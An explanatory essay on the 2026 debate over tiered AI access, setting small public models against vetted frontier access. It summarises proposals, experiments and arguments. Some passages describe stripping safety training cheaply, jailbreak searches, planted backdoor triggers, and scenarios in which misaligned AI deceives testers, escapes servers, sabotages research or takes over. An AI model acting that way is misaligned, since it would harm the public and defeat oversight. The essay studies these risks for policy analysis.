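# Small Models for the Public, Frontier Models for the Few: The Debate over Tiered Access to AI

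## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Under tiered access to artificial intelligence, a model's capabilities determine who may use it and on what terms. In the simplest version, the public gets deliberately less capable models, while only developers, governments and vetted users have access to the most capable ones. The models that anyone may use form the public tier, and the rest form the restricted tier. Supporters expect students, hobbyists and small firms to keep most of what they want from AI. Capabilities that could help someone break into a hospital network or design a pathogen would be available only to people who are accountable for how they use them.

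Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The lowest tier is for people who want to learn what AI is and how to work with it. They don't need a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). Toh and Jain argue that a "small or distilled model" would teach them most of this with a fraction of the potential for misuse, so anyone could download it and use it anonymously. The middle tier would give researchers, software developers and businesses stronger models, with stricter registration and identity checks for more capable ones. Only vetted organisations would reach the top tier, through a service that records what they do and can revoke their access. Regulators or a standards body, rather than companies, would set the boundaries between tiers. This plan gives ordinary businesses more access than the strictest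 version of the proposal, which would limit both industry and the public to small or specialised models.

### Weights, parameters and compute

The models in dispute are networks of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are recorded as numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that during training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, its adjustable numbers, nearly all of which are weights. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026).

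Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Regulators like it because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it tracks ability only loosely, and more loosely as algorithms improve, so Toh and Jain would let it raise a model's tier but never lower it. Parameter count has a similar defect, so capping a model's size does not fully cap its ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come less from bigger models than from extra training after the main run and from letting models compute for longer on each question.

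A trained model's weights are stored in a file. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download that file, then run and modify the model. With hosted access, the provider keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to the model, so the provider can monitor use, refuse requests and revoke access.

### Four ways to weaken a public model

Suppose a programmer runs a small online shop. Her checkout page fails for some customers, and she also wants to know whether a thief could access the card numbers. The help a coding assistant can give her depends on how its maker has restricted it.

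The maker might give the shopkeeper a smaller, distilled model. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The usual motive is to save computing resources. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, presents it as a way to fit most of a large model's performance onto a laptop or phone. The shopkeeper could run such an assistant on her own machine, without sending her code to anyone, and it would probably repair a single faulty function. It would be more likely to fail if the fault lay in how the payment service, the database and the browser interact.

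In *Position*, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) turn this route into a draft regulation. Any laboratory that releases a frontier model would also have to publish an "analog" within one to three months. This would be a distilled, open-weight model with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, or 14 to 140 billion for a model the size of Kimi K3. They want to give outside researchers something to study, on the theory that safety methods found in the small model carry over to the large one. The laboratory could still sell the large model to the public, so the plan is a better argument that a small public release is feasible than that a restricted tier is wise.

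A narrow model is one built or trained for a single domain or task. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives processing insurance claims and classifying images as examples, and leaves such systems out of its proposal for regulating the frontier. An early example in programming was Deep TabNine, an autocompletion tool trained on about two million files of code. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists it among the first uses of GPT-2. Such a tool can complete lines of code as a programmer types, but it can't read a customer's complaint and work out which line to suspect. The boundary of the category is unclear, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts some models of protein structure as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to many tasks. A narrow model in a dangerous domain may also need more control than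 a general-purpose chatbot. Toh and Jain accept this, and assign a system to the highest tier that any one of its risk measures indicates.

An older model costs its maker nothing extra to produce, because the public uses what was at the frontier a year or two ago. For the shopkeeper it may be nearly as good, depending on what she asks. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and for Claude Mythos Preview, the stronger model that Anthropic kept from general release in April 2026. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the two scored 91.3% and 94.6%. On a test of turning flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the older model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and the newer one 181 times. A delay of one generation can therefore withhold little capability in one field and almost all of it in another. The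 delay also sets no permanent limit on what the public can use, since today's frontier model will be released to them later.

The remaining method leaves the model as strong as it was and adds safeguards: refusals, filters, or rerouting of sensitive requests to a weaker model. This version would trace the checkout fault through the whole system, but it might refuse to tell the shopkeeper how a thief would exploit the hole it found, even though she owns the shop. Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing AI models, had a similar problem when autonomous agents broke into its systems in July 2026. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published that October, safeguards on frontier models blocked the security team's requests for help in analysing the attack, and the team finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it could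 run itself.

Unlike the other methods, safeguards leave the ability in the model for anyone who gets past them. US policy has recognised this. A definition that NTIA, the federal telecommunications agency, used in its report on open models counts a model as "dual-use" even if its developer ships it with safeguards meant to block the unsafe abilities. The difference matters when interpreting the restrictions that companies imposed in 2026, which mostly used safeguards or limited who could use the model, and left the model at full size. These restrictions provide direct evidence about those two methods, but much less about small models.

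### Who may use it, who may download it, whether to build it

Arguments about "open" and "closed" AI tend to run several decisions together. Toh and Jain pull two of them apart with a pair of limits. Their Capability Boundary is a ceiling on what anyone should build or deploy, $C \le C_{\max}$, where $C$ is a system's capability. Their Accessibility Boundary governs who may have whatever lies below that ceiling:

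$$X \le B(C, A, D, S)$$

Here $X$ is the breadth of access, from 0 for nobody to 1 for anonymous download by anyone. The permitted breadth $B$ shrinks as capability, autonomy ($A$) or the stakes of the domain ($D$) rise, grows with demonstrated safety ($S$), and reaches zero at the ceiling. Toh and Jain give no measured values and call their curves illustrative. The inequality is a principle, and a regulator would still have to find the numbers.

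It also uses $X$ for both how many people can use a model and whether they can download it, though a model can have many users without being downloadable. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, treat these separately. They call each way of reaching a model an "access style" and the full set of styles available to different groups an "access regime". For the same model, a company might give a government safety institute the weights, let trusted researchers retrain it through the company's servers, and let the public chat with it.

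The decisions are less separate in practice than in principle. A developer can give weights only to approved users, but it cannot see whether they share them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked 12 days after its maker began offering hosted access. After a leak or an open release, nobody can decide who may use the model. Distillation also links the decisions, because someone must build a stronger teacher model before a public model can be distilled from it. A distilled public tier therefore does not satisfy anyone who thinks the stronger model should not exist.

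### From GPT-2 to the release gradient

OpenAI tried a version of the proposal in 2019 with GPT-2, which could write coherent paragraphs, a new ability at the time. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would withhold the full model for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. OpenAI instead released what it called "a much smaller model", with 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review noted was 8% of the full size. It released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters in May and August, and the full 1.5 billion in November. During the staged release, four research groups studied the larger versions under agreements with the company. The arrangement resembled the proposal in giving the public less capable models and vetted partners the best one, but OpenAI trained the small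 models separately instead of distilling them from the large one.

OpenAI meant the staged release of GPT-2 as a delay. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the aim as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust, and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose who gets early access next time. It is hard to say what the nine months achieved. When OpenAI released the last version, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers in a Cornell survey had rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version, 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. But Solaiman and colleagues conceded that their monitoring of public forums would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and outsiders had by then replicated the model. One student who replicated it decided not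 to publish the result, while another group published theirs, partly to show that replication was feasible. The delay may have prevented harm, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) proposed controlling how a model is used instead of rationing copies of it. He compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. The developer sets use controls, which govern who may do what with the system, and adds controls on modification and reproduction so that users cannot retrain the model to remove the use controls. He argues that publishing only part of a system does not achieve this. Microsoft researchers, for example, released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the code that turns its output into text, because the output was often offensive. Users either could not get text from it or found substitute code online and had the complete system.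 Shevlane's early example of structured access was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through the company's servers. Because structured access does not require a weaker model, it is a precursor of the safeguarded version and the restricted tier, but not of the small public model.

Solaiman, who had led the GPT-2 report, then arranged the options along a gradient with six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open with training data and code included. In her review of releases from 2018 to 2022, she found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters had mostly been released near the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, stayed closed, although no rule required this split by size.

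### Why 2026, and where the sides part

For several years companies preferred to release strong models with safeguards. Whether to restrict access became a practical question when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive security work and the White House followed with an executive order at the start of June. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the order to the day before OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal framework. By August the administration had a "voluntary" framework for frontier models, which *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes as voluntary in name only.

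There are three main positions in the debate. The first is that the public should have small or narrow models and only vetted parties should have access to frontier models. The second is that ordinary users should be kept close to the frontier, through hosted access and safeguards if necessary. Its supporters fear a wide internal-public gap, the difference between what a developer uses itself and what everyone else can use. Zvi Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026) expresses this fear, predicting that a human-level system will exist inside a company long before the public sees it. The third position, held by defenders of open models, is that control should be spread among many holders of the weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that more than 20 companies backed in July, bases its case for this on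 the history of open-source software.

Evidence can help answer many of the disputed questions. How much of a teacher model's ability does a student model keep? Do small, narrow models retain enough dangerous ability to give a malicious user real uplift, meaning help beyond what other available means provide? How long would a public tier stay behind, given open-weight rivals and adversarial distillation, which copies a model's ability from its outputs without the provider's permission? Did restricted access work when companies and governments tried it in 2026? Which laws could enforce the tiers, whether through licences, export rules or compute thresholds (legal triggers based on how much computation went into training)?

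## The case for small public models and vetted frontier access

The argument for giving the public small models and reserving the frontier for vetted users has five premises:

1. The more capable a model is, the more harm someone can do with it.
2. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
3. Most everyday uses of AI do not need a frontier model.
4. If the public gets new abilities late, defenders can use the interval to prepare.
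5. Making a rare disaster less likely is worth a modest loss to many users.

The claims about harm, everyday use and delay are empirical, and each may be true in some fields and false in others. The claim about weights is a fact about files, but its importance depends on what people do with the copies. The last premise is a value judgement, so someone could accept all the facts and still reject the policy. The argument also depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that small models lack the abilities that make frontier models dangerous. If small models have those abilities, restricting access to frontier models leaves much of the danger in place.

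### How well the premises hold up

Cybersecurity gives the clearest support for the claim that harm rises with ability. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skill to better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which ordinary programmers also want from a model. Anthropic did not train the model to break into computers. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could solve a year earlier. It also completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, although nobody was defending the network.

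The argument from irreversible release is that a developer can correct the mistake of withholding a harmless model by releasing it later, but can't take back a dangerous model after release. Toh and Jain add that safety tests become less reliable after release because users retrain the model, merge it with others or connect it to tools, and the testers examined none of the resulting versions. They cite experiments in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Another group did the same to a closed model through its provider's retraining service, but a provider can detect that and close the account.

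Removing a model's refusals only exposes what it could already do, so the argument that refusals can be removed has little force against releasing a weak model. It also doesn't count against *hosted* access to a strong model, because the provider keeps its controls. To justify a weaker public model, proponents must also argue that safeguards on hosted models fail too often. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes that claim about refusals and filters, arguing that a determined user can get past them.

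Whether everyday users need frontier models depends on what they are doing. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 models that can run on local hardware, using about a million queries. On real ChatGPT prompts, the best single model matched or beat a much larger one 88.9% of the time. On a set of reasoning questions, many of them from mathematics and science, the figure was 64.9%. The larger model in the chat comparison was Qwen3-235B, a strong open-weight model but not the best available. The paper's headline figure of 88.7% for all queries also assumes that each query goes to whichever of the 20-odd models answers it best. The tests used single questions, without follow-ups or long tasks.

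The gap is clearer in programming. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (2026) compared models at the five points where a working home-automation system calls one. A 26-billion-parameter model running locally scored 90.7% overall, slightly above Anthropic's small hosted model, Haiku 4.5, at 89.6%. Only code generation separated local models from hosted ones. On one kind of program, the 26-billion-parameter model and Haiku 4.5 both scored 33, while the larger Sonnet 5 scored 100. Small models also fall behind on command-line tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), the nine-billion-parameter Tmax-9B completed 55.1% of one set at the first attempt but only 31.5% of a harder set.

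Small models seem adequate for most chatbot queries, but it is doubtful that they are adequate for programming and long technical jobs. Counting queries also gives a request for a birthday poem the same weight as a question about a fault that has stopped a factory. The evidence therefore supports giving students and casual users small models much more strongly than it supports limiting industry to them.

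A delay helps only if defenders have the model while everyone else waits. Some evidence suggests that they use early access well. Mosk found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing more than doubled their disclosures of software flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without it. Software suits this approach because vendors can often patch it within weeks. It is less clear what a public health service could do with a few months' warning of a new biological capability.

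### Toh and Jain's three tiers

The most detailed version of the scheme is Toh and Jain's Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model, a September 2026 preprint from the SAFE AI Foundation, a small US organisation. Its three tiers, *AI for Learning*, *AI for Exploration* and *Full-Scale Frontier AI*, range from anonymous downloads to vetted access. The weaker models in the middle tier might be downloadable under a licence that restricts their use. The top tier is for uses such as defence, aviation, finance and critical infrastructure. Auditors and safety testers would have access to both upper tiers.

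Four axes determine a system's tier. Capability is judged by training compute, benchmark scores and tests for dangerous abilities, and those tests count most at the border of the top tier. Autonomy runs from level 0, a system that only answers prompts, to level 4, one that can acquire resources, start other agents or change how it is deployed. The domain axis raises the tier for fields where mistakes or misuse could do great damage, including biological design and the control of infrastructure. The last axis combines a system's declared purpose with its safety record. Purpose can raise a tier but never lower it, so a developer can't get a powerful agent into the lowest tier by calling it educational.

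Each axis yields a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest one decides:

$$T = \max\{T_C(C),\ T_A(A),\ T_D(D),\ T_S(S)\}$$

Here $C$ is capability, $A$ is autonomy, $D$ is the consequences of the domain, and $S$ is the usage and safety indicator. Because the formula takes the maximum rather than the average, low scores on three axes cannot offset a high score on the fourth.

Suppose two models have three billion parameters each. One is a chatbot distilled from a frontier model and offered to schools. The other designs proteins for research laboratories. Toh and Jain set no numerical cut-offs, but their criteria give roughly these results:

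| Axis | Distilled chatbot | Biological design model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1, if tests find no dangerous ability | 1 on general ability, higher if tests find biological uplift |
| Autonomy | 1, only answers prompts | 1, only answers prompts |
| Domain | 1, general purpose | At least 2, biological design |
| Usage and safety | 1, education | 2 for research, 3 for operational use |
| **Resulting tier** | **1** | **2 or 3** |

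The two models are the same size, and the protein model may be useless outside protein design. It still needs tighter control, because the worst use of a protein designer is more harmful than the worst use of a homework helper. How much small biological models would help someone cause harm is a separate empirical question, but under this rule neither small size nor a narrow purpose is enough to justify making a model public. That is a problem for any version of the proposal that treats "domain-specific" models as safe to release.

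The chatbot may not belong in the lowest tier, where the table puts it. Toh and Jain say that a system whose safeguards people can remove should get the narrowest access in its tier, or move up a tier until better evidence arrives. They also report that safeguards can be cheaply removed from open-weight models. Read strictly, the rule could push almost every downloadable chatbot out of the tier they designed for such models. The sensible fix is to require no safeguards in the lowest tier, because a model belongs there only if it would be harmless without them. Whether a model qualifies would then depend entirely on the tests for dangerous abilities.

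Toh and Jain also restate their limit on access, $X \le B$, in terms of risk. A regulator may widen access only while

$$R(C, A, D, K) \le R_{\max}$$

Here $R$ is the expected harm, $R_{\max}$ the most harm a regulator will tolerate, and $K$ the strength of the remaining controls, which depends on the breadth of access and the system's demonstrated safety. The regulator starts from the system's capability, autonomy and domain, and considers wider and wider access, $X$. Wider access weakens the controls, which raises the expected harm. The limit $B$ is the widest access at which the expected harm is still tolerable. Control falls sharply when the weights become public, so a regulator could reasonably allow millions of people to use a model through its provider but nobody to download it. The formula requires an estimate of $R$, and nobody has a reliable one for a frontier model, least of all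 for rare disasters.

Toh and Jain consider three options for who should assign the tiers. Developers could classify their own models, which is quick but unverified. Legislators could set thresholds in law, as the EU has done for compute, but legal thresholds are crude and slow to change, though they carry authority. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluators, with national AI safety institutes certifying systems and an international body publishing common criteria, much as the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes internet protocols. The comparison is weaker than it looks because companies adopt internet protocols so that their products can connect to everyone else's. A company that accepts a high tier loses customers, and it gains little if a rival in another country ignores the classification.

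Toh and Jain expect some weights to leak and some developers to publish theirs anyway, so they claim only that tiers would make the spread of frontier models rarer and more expensive. They also admit that restricting access to frontier models concentrates power, which they hope a broad middle tier will reduce.

### Differential access for defenders

In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed "differential access", a plan to give cyber defenders better tools than attackers have. Developers would promote wide use of low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones, and deny access to the most dangerous by default. They would still give selected defenders access to the most dangerous capabilities, because attackers may steal a frontier model, build their own, or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier, and defenders without comparable tools would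 be unprepared.

The institute would select defenders by how securely they can handle a powerful model and by how many others depend on them. In its example of managed access, the maker of a major operating system gets the model with minimal safeguards. A smaller security firm can use it to produce a working demonstration of a flaw but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary version with safeguards. All of them use the same full-size model, with safeguards that depend on the user.

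Vetting leaves out many of the organisations that need help most. Hospitals, schools and water utilities are frequent targets, but often lack the staff to run such a model safely. The institute would reach them through their software suppliers and security contractors, or through a government service that carries out simulated attacks on their behalf. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) raises a related worry that the benefits of very small partner groups depend on one vendor's private choices. It favours verifying many more defenders, and points to an OpenAI programme that planned to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The stakes are higher for whole countries. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), price, poor infrastructure or another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from capabilities its adversaries have.

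The institute also suggests giving defenders less than the full model. If a model poses both biological and cyber risks, its developer could offer security firms a version that is good only at software and cybersecurity. One method is to distil only the behaviours needed for a particular defensive job into a smaller model. Another is unlearning, which tries to disrupt a trained model's knowledge of unwanted subjects. The institute thinks these methods might resist attack better than refusals and filters, but calls for more research into whether the resulting tools would still be useful.

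Later experiments support part of this idea. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, then suppressed its Korean, but a short round of retraining brought it back. They then distilled the suppressed model into a student that started with random weights. The student learned English but relearned Korean much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen any, because it had copied only the teacher's outputs, which did not reveal the suppressed knowledge. Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model with random noise and repairing it by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing.

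Roland and colleagues build the separation in from the start by adding small modules to a network and directing much of what it learns about each sensitive subject into that subject's module. After one training run, the developer can switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for vetted users such as a vaccine laboratory. They tested the method at sizes up to five billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, switching off a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. The removal also held up under modest retraining, though Roland and colleagues expect a better-resourced attacker to recover some of the knowledge.

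Neither method yet produces a defence-only tool. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted specialist text, but not whether anyone could use them to carry out an attack. Removing cybersecurity papers from the training data may do little to reduce a strong coding model's hacking skill if that skill comes from understanding code in general, as it does with Mythos Preview. The institute itself notes that automated penetration testing, which probes a network for weaknesses, shows a defender what to fix and an attacker where to enter. Narrowing a model can withhold biology knowledge from someone who needs only cyber tools, but it can't easily remove the ability to exploit flaws while keeping the ability to find them.

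### Small models for public scrutiny

The "analog" mandate that Upadhyay and colleagues propose would also put small distilled models in public hands, but its purpose is to open frontier systems to outside study, not to restrict them. Besides the cap of 0.5–5% of the original's size and the release lag of one to three months, the mandate would require laboratories to use the same training data and a closely matching architecture, and to document the analog well enough for others to reproduce it. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an eight-billion-parameter analog at $92,759, about 0.1% of a frontier training budget.

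For outside scrutiny to work this way, findings from a small model have to apply to a large one. The main evidence concerns steering vectors, patterns that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues describe, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed the bad behaviour it caused. They then translated the vector for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it cut the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to less than 5%. In a second experiment, vectors from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters worked in a model with 8 billion.

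These results are encouraging, but they come from very small models. Kimi K3 is 350 times the size of the largest model in those steering tests, and Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours peculiar to frontier models may not appear in their analogs. If a method of suppressing bad behaviour carries over from the small model to the large one, a method of provoking it might too, and attackers could practise on the public copy. Upadhyay and colleagues would use the release lag for safety checks and require an evaluation before publication. These measures may catch known attacks, but they can't stop people from discovering new ones on a model they have downloaded.

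### Where to draw the lines

Any boundary between tiers will be partly arbitrary. A model just above it may be no more dangerous than one just below, yet their users face very different rules. A more serious problem is that models of a given size become more capable over time. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that the best local model of 2023 handled 23.2% of their queries and the best of 2025 handled 71.3%. A size limit that kept the public tier weak in 2023 would have admitted far more capable models two years later. Under the analog mandate, the models that laboratories must give away would also get larger as frontier models grow, because the cap is a percentage of frontier model size.

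Proponents reply that capability should set the boundary, not size. Toh and Jain rely mainly on capability tests, so a small model that crosses a dangerous threshold would move to a more restricted tier. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy would keep reviewing its tiers as models improve and defenders fix old weaknesses. Where open-weight models already match a restricted one, it thinks developers may do better to promote access than to guard capabilities attackers already have. On this view, an imprecise boundary is tolerable because regulators can correct it.

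That answer works well for hosted models, because a provider can change the terms of access in either direction, but poorly for downloads. If a regulator puts a downloadable model in the public tier and later decides that it belongs in a higher one, people will already have copies. The original tests may also have understated what the model could do. The institute cites a case in which researchers raised a model's score on a set of hacking exercises to 95%, from previous results of 72% or less, by using better prompts and ordinary software tools, without changing the weights. A regulator that takes irreversible release seriously would have to set the limit for downloadable models well below the level that worries it today, to allow for improvements that users will make later. A wider margin would make the public's models less useful.

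## The case for keeping the public close to the frontier

Toh and Jain think safety justifies the distance between their tiers. Some of the people most worried about an AI catastrophe think this distance is itself dangerous. They worry about the internal-public gap, because a company that withholds its best model from the public can still use it, including to build the next one. If the public only ever had small models, the gap would be permanent and would widen as the frontier advanced.

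### Why a check at release may come too late

The most direct version of this argument is *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026 on a blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. It is about two disasters that would unfold in much the same way. In one, an AI system takes over the world in pursuit of goals that no human has. In the other, it does so on behalf of one person or a small group. The essay simplifies the route to both into a loop:

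1. A company puts a model to work internally. Staff use it and it does AI research on its own, but the public has no access.
2. The model develops a more capable successor.
3. The company releases the successor. If the successor can take over and wants to, it does. Otherwise the company puts it to work internally and the loop starts again.

A safety check at release, when the catastrophe happens, may come too late because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. If that model was misaligned, meaning it had goals its developers did not intend, its successor may be misaligned too. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 fully automates research at the leading company in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, long after anyone could have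 intervened. The scenario is fiction, so it illustrates the order of events but is not evidence that they are likely.

The essay grants that a company could in theory refuse to release such a system, because taking over from inside a company requires more ability than taking over after a public release. But it argues that a refusal probably wouldn't last. A system that capable might appear safe in tests, outmanoeuvre opponents of its release, or escape from the company's servers. Competition would also push the company to release something so useful, and someone might steal the system and release it.

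The essay makes two claims that need different support. The first is that oversight should begin before a model starts automating research. This follows fairly directly if models will automate research and can pass on their goals, and it would hold even if the public never got the model. The second is that earlier release makes a bad outcome less likely, because people would see what AI can do while they still had time to react, more of them would have frontier capabilities, and outsiders could use the models for safety research. These benefits are plausible, but the essay supports them with judgement rather than measurement, and it calls its recommendation tentative.

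### What delay does to misuse and to rivals

The essay concedes that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, once models pose a real risk of catastrophic misuse. It calls the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, because delay also keeps the models from defenders and slows learning about the risks. In the longer run, it argues, delay is probably harmful, because the worst weapons may come from technologies that future superintelligent systems invent, and coping with those would depend on how well society had adapted in general. The tradeoff also differs by field. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, and refusing biological requests does less harm to defenders.

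The essay even concedes that the best way to limit misuse might be to keep public models permanently behind, so that defenders always have better tools. This is close to the strict small-model proposal. But the essay warns that the policy could be expensive and hard to sustain. If it broke down, say after a leak, people would face one large jump in public capability instead of several small ones they could have adapted to.

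The biggest drawback of release may be that it helps rivals. They can use a public model to automate their own research or distil from its outputs, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. Delaying release slows both. The essay's guess is that release is still worthwhile, and it suggests blocking requests for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to do. But outside safety research can closely resemble the work that such a filter blocks, so the filter would also remove some of the benefits of release that the essay hopes for.

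The essay recommends that companies not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. In a footnote, it goes further for models close to automating AI research, recommending that companies release them *before* using them for that research. Tiered schemes usually give insiders access first. By the essay's standard, a public tier of small models would be acceptable only if developers also slowed their own development and internal use.

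Slowing the frontier could keep the public closer to it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that six writers, including two who worked on *AI 2027*, published a plan in July to slow research, make laboratories more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. One of the six, Thomas Larsen, talked of stretching development over perhaps a decade. At that pace, a few months' delay in public access would matter much less.

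### The argument against secrecy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued against hidden development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed at the time that a new frontier capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, competitors and being shut down. A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the newest systems were trustworthy, he argued, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

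Kokotajlo thinks the likeliest result is that this group ends up with misaligned systems and believes they are safe. If the systems do work as intended, the group has unprecedented power over everyone else. Involving the government doesn't reassure him, because he argues that once company leaders have brought the president into the project, the president will see a whistleblower as a traitor. This is a serious objection to any scheme that reserves frontier models for developers and governments, because it gives a reason to doubt that either would check the other.

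He used to think that openness would set off a race. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can either way, and that foreign governments will learn about secret work through spying. He gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which the Soviet Union discovered even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo's remedy is for companies to report how their best internal models score on capability tests and publish a "safety case", a documented argument that they are not endangering the public. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use, without publishing the weights. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into safety. The range is so wide that the estimate is a guess, and he says he is not confident in the policy details.

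One reader replied to Kokotajlo that even with publicity, the developers or the president would still set the system's goals. Kokotajlo agrees that the same few people would make the decisions, but he expects better-informed debate and a lower risk that they seize power. His plan seems more likely to catch honest mistakes than to stop people who intend to abuse their position.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) offers a more practical argument for the point about timing. METR, which evaluates frontier models, compares testing before release to crash-testing cars, an approach that suits a product that mainly endangers its users. An AI model can do harm before release, because someone may steal its weights, an employee may misuse it, or it may sabotage research or copy itself off the company's hardware. METR therefore recommends testing before widespread internal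 use, stronger security and monitoring inside the company, and more disclosure. Vetting the outside users of a restricted tier would not address any of these dangers.

But METR does not ask companies to release models sooner, and it calls testing before release necessary. It also points out that if the public knows an unreleased image generator can produce photorealistic fakes, people can be suspicious of images without ever using it. Disclosure might therefore provide some of the public awareness that *Beware delaying public deployment* attributes to release.

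### Broad hosted access with safeguards

The companies' case for release has more to do with customers. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit its preview of GPT-5.6 to approved customers, a group of about 20, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. OpenAI complied, but argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become "the long-term default". It said the arrangement kept the best tools from ordinary users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad.

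OpenAI wants to serve the full-size model to almost everyone and control what they do with it. It trains the model to refuse prohibited requests. Separate classifiers check answers on cybersecurity and biology as the model writes them, and in higher-risk cases they can pause an answer while a larger model reviews the conversation. Reviewers can also look for patterns across an account, which helps them tell a persistent attacker from a security researcher who asks one alarming question. Approved defenders can get help with more sensitive tasks. OpenAI also offers smaller models, but customers choose them for price and speed. Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-5.6 models, costs a fifth as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as Sol, the largest.

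How well this works depends on how often people get past the safeguards. OpenAI reports using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, attacks that defeat the safeguards in many different situations. But OpenAI does not report in its announcement how often attacks still succeeded. It acknowledges that no single safeguard will stop a determined attacker and that its filters will sometimes block legitimate work.

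There is also an economic argument for wide access. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a laboratory has only a short time to earn high margins on a model before competitors catch up, so every week of delay is costly. He adds that investors are not paying for $100 billion data centres to serve a hundred approved companies. This gives companies a strong reason to resist a small restricted tier. For someone who wants slower development, though, it may count in favour of one, because lower revenue could mean less money for the next model. That effect isn't certain, since laboratories could raise money from the government or through private demonstrations to investors, as one commenter suggests under the July 2026 essay *Model access for third-parties*.

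Broad hosted access also leaves part of the gap between a company's staff and the public. OpenAI objected to a delay the government had requested, but made no promise about how long its own staff would use a model before customers could. Employees may also work without the filters that restrict everyone else. A company can therefore support wide release and still let an unreleased model automate its research, which is the greatest concern in *Beware delaying public deployment*.

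### Tools for everyone, AGI for nobody

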